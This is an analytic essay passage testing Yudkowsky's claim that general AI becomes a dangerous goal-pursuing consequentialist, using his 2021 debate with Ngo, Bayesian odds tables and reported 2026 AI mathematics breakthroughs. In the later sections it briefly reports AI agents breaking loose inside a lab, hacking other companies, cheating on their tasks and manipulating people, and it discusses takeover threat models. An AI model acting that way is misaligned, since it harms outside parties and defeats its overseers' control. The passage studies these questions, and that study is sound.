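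Leaving the threshold unspecified would be worse than any of these choices. Suppose a defender says only that every system above *some* level of generality is a consequentialist. If someone finds a non-consequentialist that scores 57, the defender can reply that the level must be higher than 57, and can reply the same way to one that scores 80. No finite list of systems can refute this claim while a more general system remains possible.

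### When a result below the threshold is evidence

Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how strongly each one predicted it:

new odds = old odds × (probability if the thesis is true / probability if the rival is true)

Take someone who starts at 50% on the thesis and 50% on a rival that expects very capable AI to remain a tool. The probabilities here are only illustrative:

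| Observation | If the thesis is true | If the rival is true | Confidence in the thesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new narrow system is harmless | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |
| A new narrow system pursues goals of its own and does harm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| More general systems are more goal-directed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| More general systems are no more goal-directed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| A narrow system is first to do something that supposedly required generality | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |

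A harmless narrow system barely changes confidence in the thesis, because both theories predict it. Ten such systems would reduce confidence to 37% if each were an independent test, but the later ones add much less if they are all harmless for the same reason. A rising trend doubles the odds in favour of the thesis, and a flat one cuts them by two thirds.

None of these numbers follows from the restricted thesis alone. It concerns only systems above the threshold, so goal-directedness below it could rise, stay flat or fall. To give a rising trend a probability of 0.80, a defender also needs a claim that goal-directedness increases with capability, such as Soares's. Researchers could test that claim using METR's time horizon or a broader measure of capability, such as the index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 the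 following June.

For the last row, a defender must name a feat, say that a general consequentialist will probably do it before any narrow system does, and count it against the thesis if a narrow system does it first. Without one of these additions, a threshold claim can't be used to predict what happens below the threshold.

### Boiling water

A defender can reply that many physical systems change abruptly at a threshold. At sea level, water stays liquid as it warms from 20 °C to 99 °C, then boils at 100 °C, and the fact that it didn't boil earlier is no evidence against the theory of boiling. AI might change just as abruptly, in which case a long run of harmless systems would be weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

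Recent progress gives this reply some support. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability and says that frontier AI shows a nearly binary pattern, in which it usually plays a game about as efficiently as people do once it understands how the game works. ARC Prize designed the test but did not foresee this change, as it had expected efficiency to go on separating people from AI. However, this evidence concerns jumps in ability rather than in whether an AI has goals.

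Physicists also have two advantages over people who study AI. They can boil water as often as they like, and they can measure its temperature without checking whether it has boiled. Nobody has seen an AI cross the pivotal threshold, and capability scores can depend on more than the model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than 35 points when ARC Prize changed the software around it.

The theory of boiling also makes predictions about water that isn't boiling. Some molecules escape from warm water and exert a pressure, called vapour pressure, which increases with temperature. Water boils when this pressure equals that of the surrounding air. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation describes the increase approximately:

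ln(P₂/P₁) = (L/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the vapour pressures at temperatures T₁ and T₂, measured from absolute zero, L is the heat needed to evaporate a fixed amount of water, and R is a constant. The vapour pressure is about 19.9 kilopascals at 60 °C and about 47.4 at 80 °C. Someone who had never seen water boil could use these two measurements to calculate that the pressure would reach 101.3 kilopascals, the normal air pressure at sea level, at about 99.6 °C. The same calculation gives a lower boiling point on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower, and climbers can check it.

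Some transitions give less warning. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze suddenly when a crystal forms. This comparison suits the defender better, because the water looks much the same until it freezes. But we know such water is likely to freeze because people have frozen other water and measured its melting point.

For the analogy to show more than that sudden changes happen, a defender would have to name a counterpart to vapour pressure, something researchers can measure in today's AIs that rises towards a known value as an AI approaches the threshold. Persistence in the face of obstacles is a candidate. But a defender who predicts that persistence will rise in this way has added a claim about degree to the claim that there is a threshold.

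## What the restricted thesis predicted for mathematics and science

Mathematics comes closest of any field to testing the restricted thesis, because Ngo and Yudkowsky recorded their expectations for it in 2021 and AI has since transformed it. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that there is "very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". By December 2026, AIs had proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open problems, and no catastrophe had followed. What this means for the thesis depends on how firm a prediction Yudkowsky had made and what kind of AI solved these problems.

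### What Yudkowsky expected

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks about mathematics were predictions of outcomes that his theory implied were likely. In others, he said only that the theory allowed an outcome. A few were guesses that he did not derive from the theory or had not thought much about.

The clearest example of what his model allowed involves the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the conjecture. People could then try to build a shallow mind that had learned a huge number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself, and let it search very widely. He wasn't sure this would work. Ngo was thinking of a more ambitious AI, one that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else.

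Yudkowsky came closer to a prediction when he described how a superhuman theorem prover would work. Human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said an AI whose inner workings resembled GPT-3's would still need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search, but that this framework might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore thought it was plausibly much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't an agent, though he added that he might be wrong.

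He also predicted that the obvious successors to the AI of 2021, once sufficiently superhuman at some task, would be "extremely liable" to generalise to taking over the world. He thought this would plausibly happen more slowly with theorem-proving, and at higher levels of ability. He didn't say how high, except that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of a village idiot and worried him more at the level of Einstein.

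Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging GPT-3 without otherwise changing it, which he called "Stack More Layers", would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. In a later discussion with Ngo, he gave Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, some credit for something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's success. He still doubted that the same design with 300 trillion parameters, trained on 10 trillion samples, would equal a human.

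In the same conversation, Ngo looked for an experiment they would disagree about. He asked about a future GPT-N that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or things it had read on the internet. If it had read them, he said, it could debate that well without being able to do science. He also didn't rule out narrow AIs writing papers that passed peer review, because he thought many such papers contribute nothing. Ngo found this reasonable but said it made tests harder to find. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid this difficulty, because an AI can't have read a proof that nobody has written.

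### The AIs that proved the theorems

For a while, specialised provers were ahead. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's design was close to the one Yudkowsky had described. But a year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary prose, and general models have produced most of the famous results since.

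The clearest case is the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if no single edge's removal would disconnect a network, some collection of loops in the network uses every edge exactly twice. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July, and that the company announced the proof as it released the model to the public. The same model writes code and answers everyday questions.

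The best evidence about how a general model searches comes from an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Anthropic reported in August that a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. After another prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, tested ideas numerically and reviewed each other's work. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

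Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes it to patient prompting of another unreleased Anthropic model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge's contribution mattered too. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had found a way to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

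OpenAI's results are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the papers the company released in October to an "internal frontier model". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the model tried about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists papers on subjects from logic to scheduling. This breadth suggests a general model rather than a specialised prover, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model's training to be sure.

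Another batch followed on 24 November, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. According to the conjecture, for flat-faced solids in any number of dimensions, the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI's estimate that the smallest counterexample constructed in the disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. No program could have found such an object by checking solids one at a time, so the AI needed an abstract argument.

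The batch also contained a method for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources, in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap among sets. Kalai had led open online collaborations on this conjecture and the Hirsch conjecture, both of which OpenAI's papers resolved. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unnamed internal model produced the Hirsch result, and that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it took or how much people steered the work. The range of subjects again suggests a general model.

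| Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI might make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone | Permission | It has |
| A shallow prover might prove the ABC conjecture | Permission | Largely untested, because general models took the lead |
| A prover like GPT-3 would need an outer framework to direct its search | Prediction | Half right, because Claude searched widely but directed much of the search itself |
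| Sufficiently superhuman AI is liable to generalise to taking over the world, more slowly if the task is theorem-proving | Prediction | No takeover, but he named no level of ability at which to expect one |
| More layers alone won't turn GPT-6 into a true AGI | Guess | Untested, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning |

The third outcome matters most for the thesis. Yudkowsky thought a prover might be relatively safe if developers kept the search separate from the part that recognises patterns. In the August experiment, Claude chose which ideas to pursue, gave work to its copies and ran tests to see which ideas would fail. This was consequentialist cognition, because Claude chose actions for what they would reveal. The mathematical results therefore don't show a general system working without such cognition, so they don't refute the restricted thesis.

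They do raise a problem for Soares's account of persistence. The staff member's later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress. OpenAI also told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up. An AI that strongly wanted a proof shouldn't need such encouragement. In these cases a person supplied some of the persistence that Soares expects from the AI, although the later work on the Riemann hypothesis may have needed less encouragement.

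### Narrow tools and general agents in science

Mathematics supports one part of Yudkowsky's order-of-arrival claim, the part about generality. AlphaProof, a specialised system, reached olympiad level first, but general models found a new way to prove a famous theorem before specialised ones did.

In biology, narrow tools have kept advancing. Yudkowsky had used "AlphaFold 3" as a name for a harmless successor to AlphaFold 2, and a real program with that name appeared in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, whereas AlphaFold 2's success at CASP14 was on single proteins. Other narrow programs, such as RFdiffusion, design new proteins, so narrow tools have gone further than a simple division between prediction and design would suggest. People still choose which molecules AlphaFold 3 analyzes and which targets RFdiffusion designs proteins for.

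In their discussion of GPT-N, Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far narrow AIs could get in science. Ngo expected such AIs to do research better than a village idiot before anyone built an AGI. He thought it would be surprising if their limit then fell in the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein, whose brains work in much the same way. Yudkowsky suspected the limit was below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

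AlphaFold 2 and its successors don't refute the restricted thesis, because people still set their questions and decide what to do with the answers. A narrow program that chose its own questions and made discoveries by pursuing them would count heavily against it. General models have begun to choose some of their own questions, as Claude did when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics requires no physical experiments, so this doesn't show whether narrow or general AI will be first to do the rest of science.

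It is also unclear how far mathematical ability carries over to other work. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. An AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This would fit Yudkowsky's ranking of theorem-proving as the safest task, but not his view that training on one hard task produces abilities that work almost everywhere.

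After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky made a new prediction in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. He wrote that the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Researchers could check this by asking the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one it had never seen. Success would support his view that the ability carries over, but it wouldn't show whether the model had goals of its own.

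The other part of the order-of-arrival claim is that AI will become dangerous before safer AI can do the work that matters. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thinks the opposite has happened, because superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world. Snider points out that Claude worked on the proof for long periods without supervision, and that there were no reports of it breaking into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider argues that this leaves time to use such models for AI safety research.

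One commenter asked how research differs from broad autonomy, given that neither needs a robot. The dates are also less favourable than Snider suggests. Williams traces the run of mathematical breakthroughs to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The agents that Yudkowsky and colleagues describe began breaking loose inside OpenAI that month, and were hacking other companies four months before the Riemann proof. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Useful research and unwanted autonomy therefore appeared at about the same time. Neither has yet amounted to a pivotal act.

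### Drexler's forecast

Someone who thinks Yudkowsky got the order wrong needs a rival forecast, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler supplied one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some services would help people develop new ones, until together they could do everything people had expected from an AGI, without anyone needing to build a single agent with long-term goals for the world.

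His forecast has done well for protein structure, where a series of specialised programs did what biologists wanted. It has done worse for mathematics, where developers have used general models rather than building separate services for topology and optimisation. OpenAI says a single model produced the October results, and Anthropic uses Claude for both number theory and programming. Yudkowsky was right to expect so much generality from one system.

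Drexler more accurately predicted how people use these systems. A user assigns a problem, the model works on it for a few hours or weeks, and the job ends with a proof. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude had any goal beyond solving the Riemann hypothesis. In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the hypothesis. He wasn't forecasting what would happen in 2026, but the actual proof didn't require anything like this.

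Drexler's defenders could also call even the most general model a service, as long as someone gives it a task, because he allowed that a service might need broad knowledge, as a good translator does. The success of general models would then not count against his forecast, but the forecast would no longer predict specialised systems. The agents that hacked other companies would still count against it, because they went beyond the tasks people had given them. On this reading, Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky about generality but disagrees about whether the goals of general systems stay within limits that people set.

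### Three replies open to a defender

A defender of the restricted thesis can explain the peaceful success of AI in mathematics in several ways. The table applies the five questions for judging a restriction to each reply:

| Question | "They aren't general enough yet" | "They are consequentialist, but confined to assigned tasks" | "The theory permitted this all along" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did proponents say it beforehand? | Yes, but without a fixed level | In part | Yes, about narrow provers |
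| Does it follow from the argument? | Only if the results needed no deep generality | In part | Yes for narrow provers, no for general agents |
| Can people tell which cases it covers in advance? | Not until someone fixes the level | Yes, if they write down the task and its limits | Yes |
| Does it make new predictions? | Not until someone fixes the level | Yes, if it says when confinement will fail | No |
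| Has anyone confirmed them? | No | Some evidence from the summer of 2026 | There are none to confirm |

The claim that these systems aren't general enough was more plausible before the Riemann proof. OpenAI's model solved only some of the 4,000 problems it tried in October, and those may have been the ones that needed the least depth. Yudkowsky himself wrote in November that people could reasonably have suspected that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it, but that Riemann was different, since it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A defender of the restricted thesis who now calls the proof shallow would have to disagree with both of them.

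The defender could instead say that "general enough" means able to perform a pivotal act. This would not be an after-the-fact excuse, because Arbital had already listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that aren't pivotal. That definition would also make the proof irrelevant to the thesis, along with everything else AI has done in science so far.

The reply about assigned tasks fits the evidence best. It is consistent with what Anthropic reported about Claude's search, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that one might train an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses to. The argument from hard problems predicts that the ability will carry over, but not whether the AI will use it. This reply weakens the thesis, though, because if training can confine a capable consequentialist to its task, a system can meet the generality qualifier without the danger that the thesis was supposed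 to imply.

To keep the claim of danger, the defender has to add that confinement will fail when breaking the limits would help with the task. The agents that hacked other companies and cheated on their own tasks are evidence for this, and MIRI's argument about obstacles had led people to expect such behaviour before it happened. However, the mathematical agents also had a hard task and access to a computer, and nobody has reported that they did anything similar. To make this reply useful, the defender would have to say beforehand which tasks, permissions and kinds of training make a breakout likely.

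Of the defences of the thesis, the appeal to permission has the best claim to predate the evidence, but it fits the evidence least well. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his model allowed for a superhuman theorem prover that isn't an agent. He was describing a system that learned shallow patterns from mathematics alone, with a separate framework to direct its search. Claude was trained on text about almost everything, writes its own programs and manages copies of itself. Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman systems are liable to generalise to taking over the world therefore applies to Claude more directly than his statement about narrow provers.

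Even if a theory really does allow an outcome, that outcome can still be evidence against it. Suppose Yudkowsky's theory had given a 40% chance that AI would become superhuman at mathematics without pursuing goals outside it, and Ngo's had given 80%. Seeing this happen would halve the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's theory, so someone who began at 50% on each would end at about 33% on his. These numbers are illustrative, since neither of them gave any. But Ngo did say he expected such an AI to be possible far beyond human level, while Yudkowsky warned him that he was underestimating how closely theorem-proving is connected to manipulating people. To the extent that the AIs of 2026 have done mathematics without pursuing goals outside it, they are evidence for Ngo's view on that point, even though he had imagined a more specialised AI.
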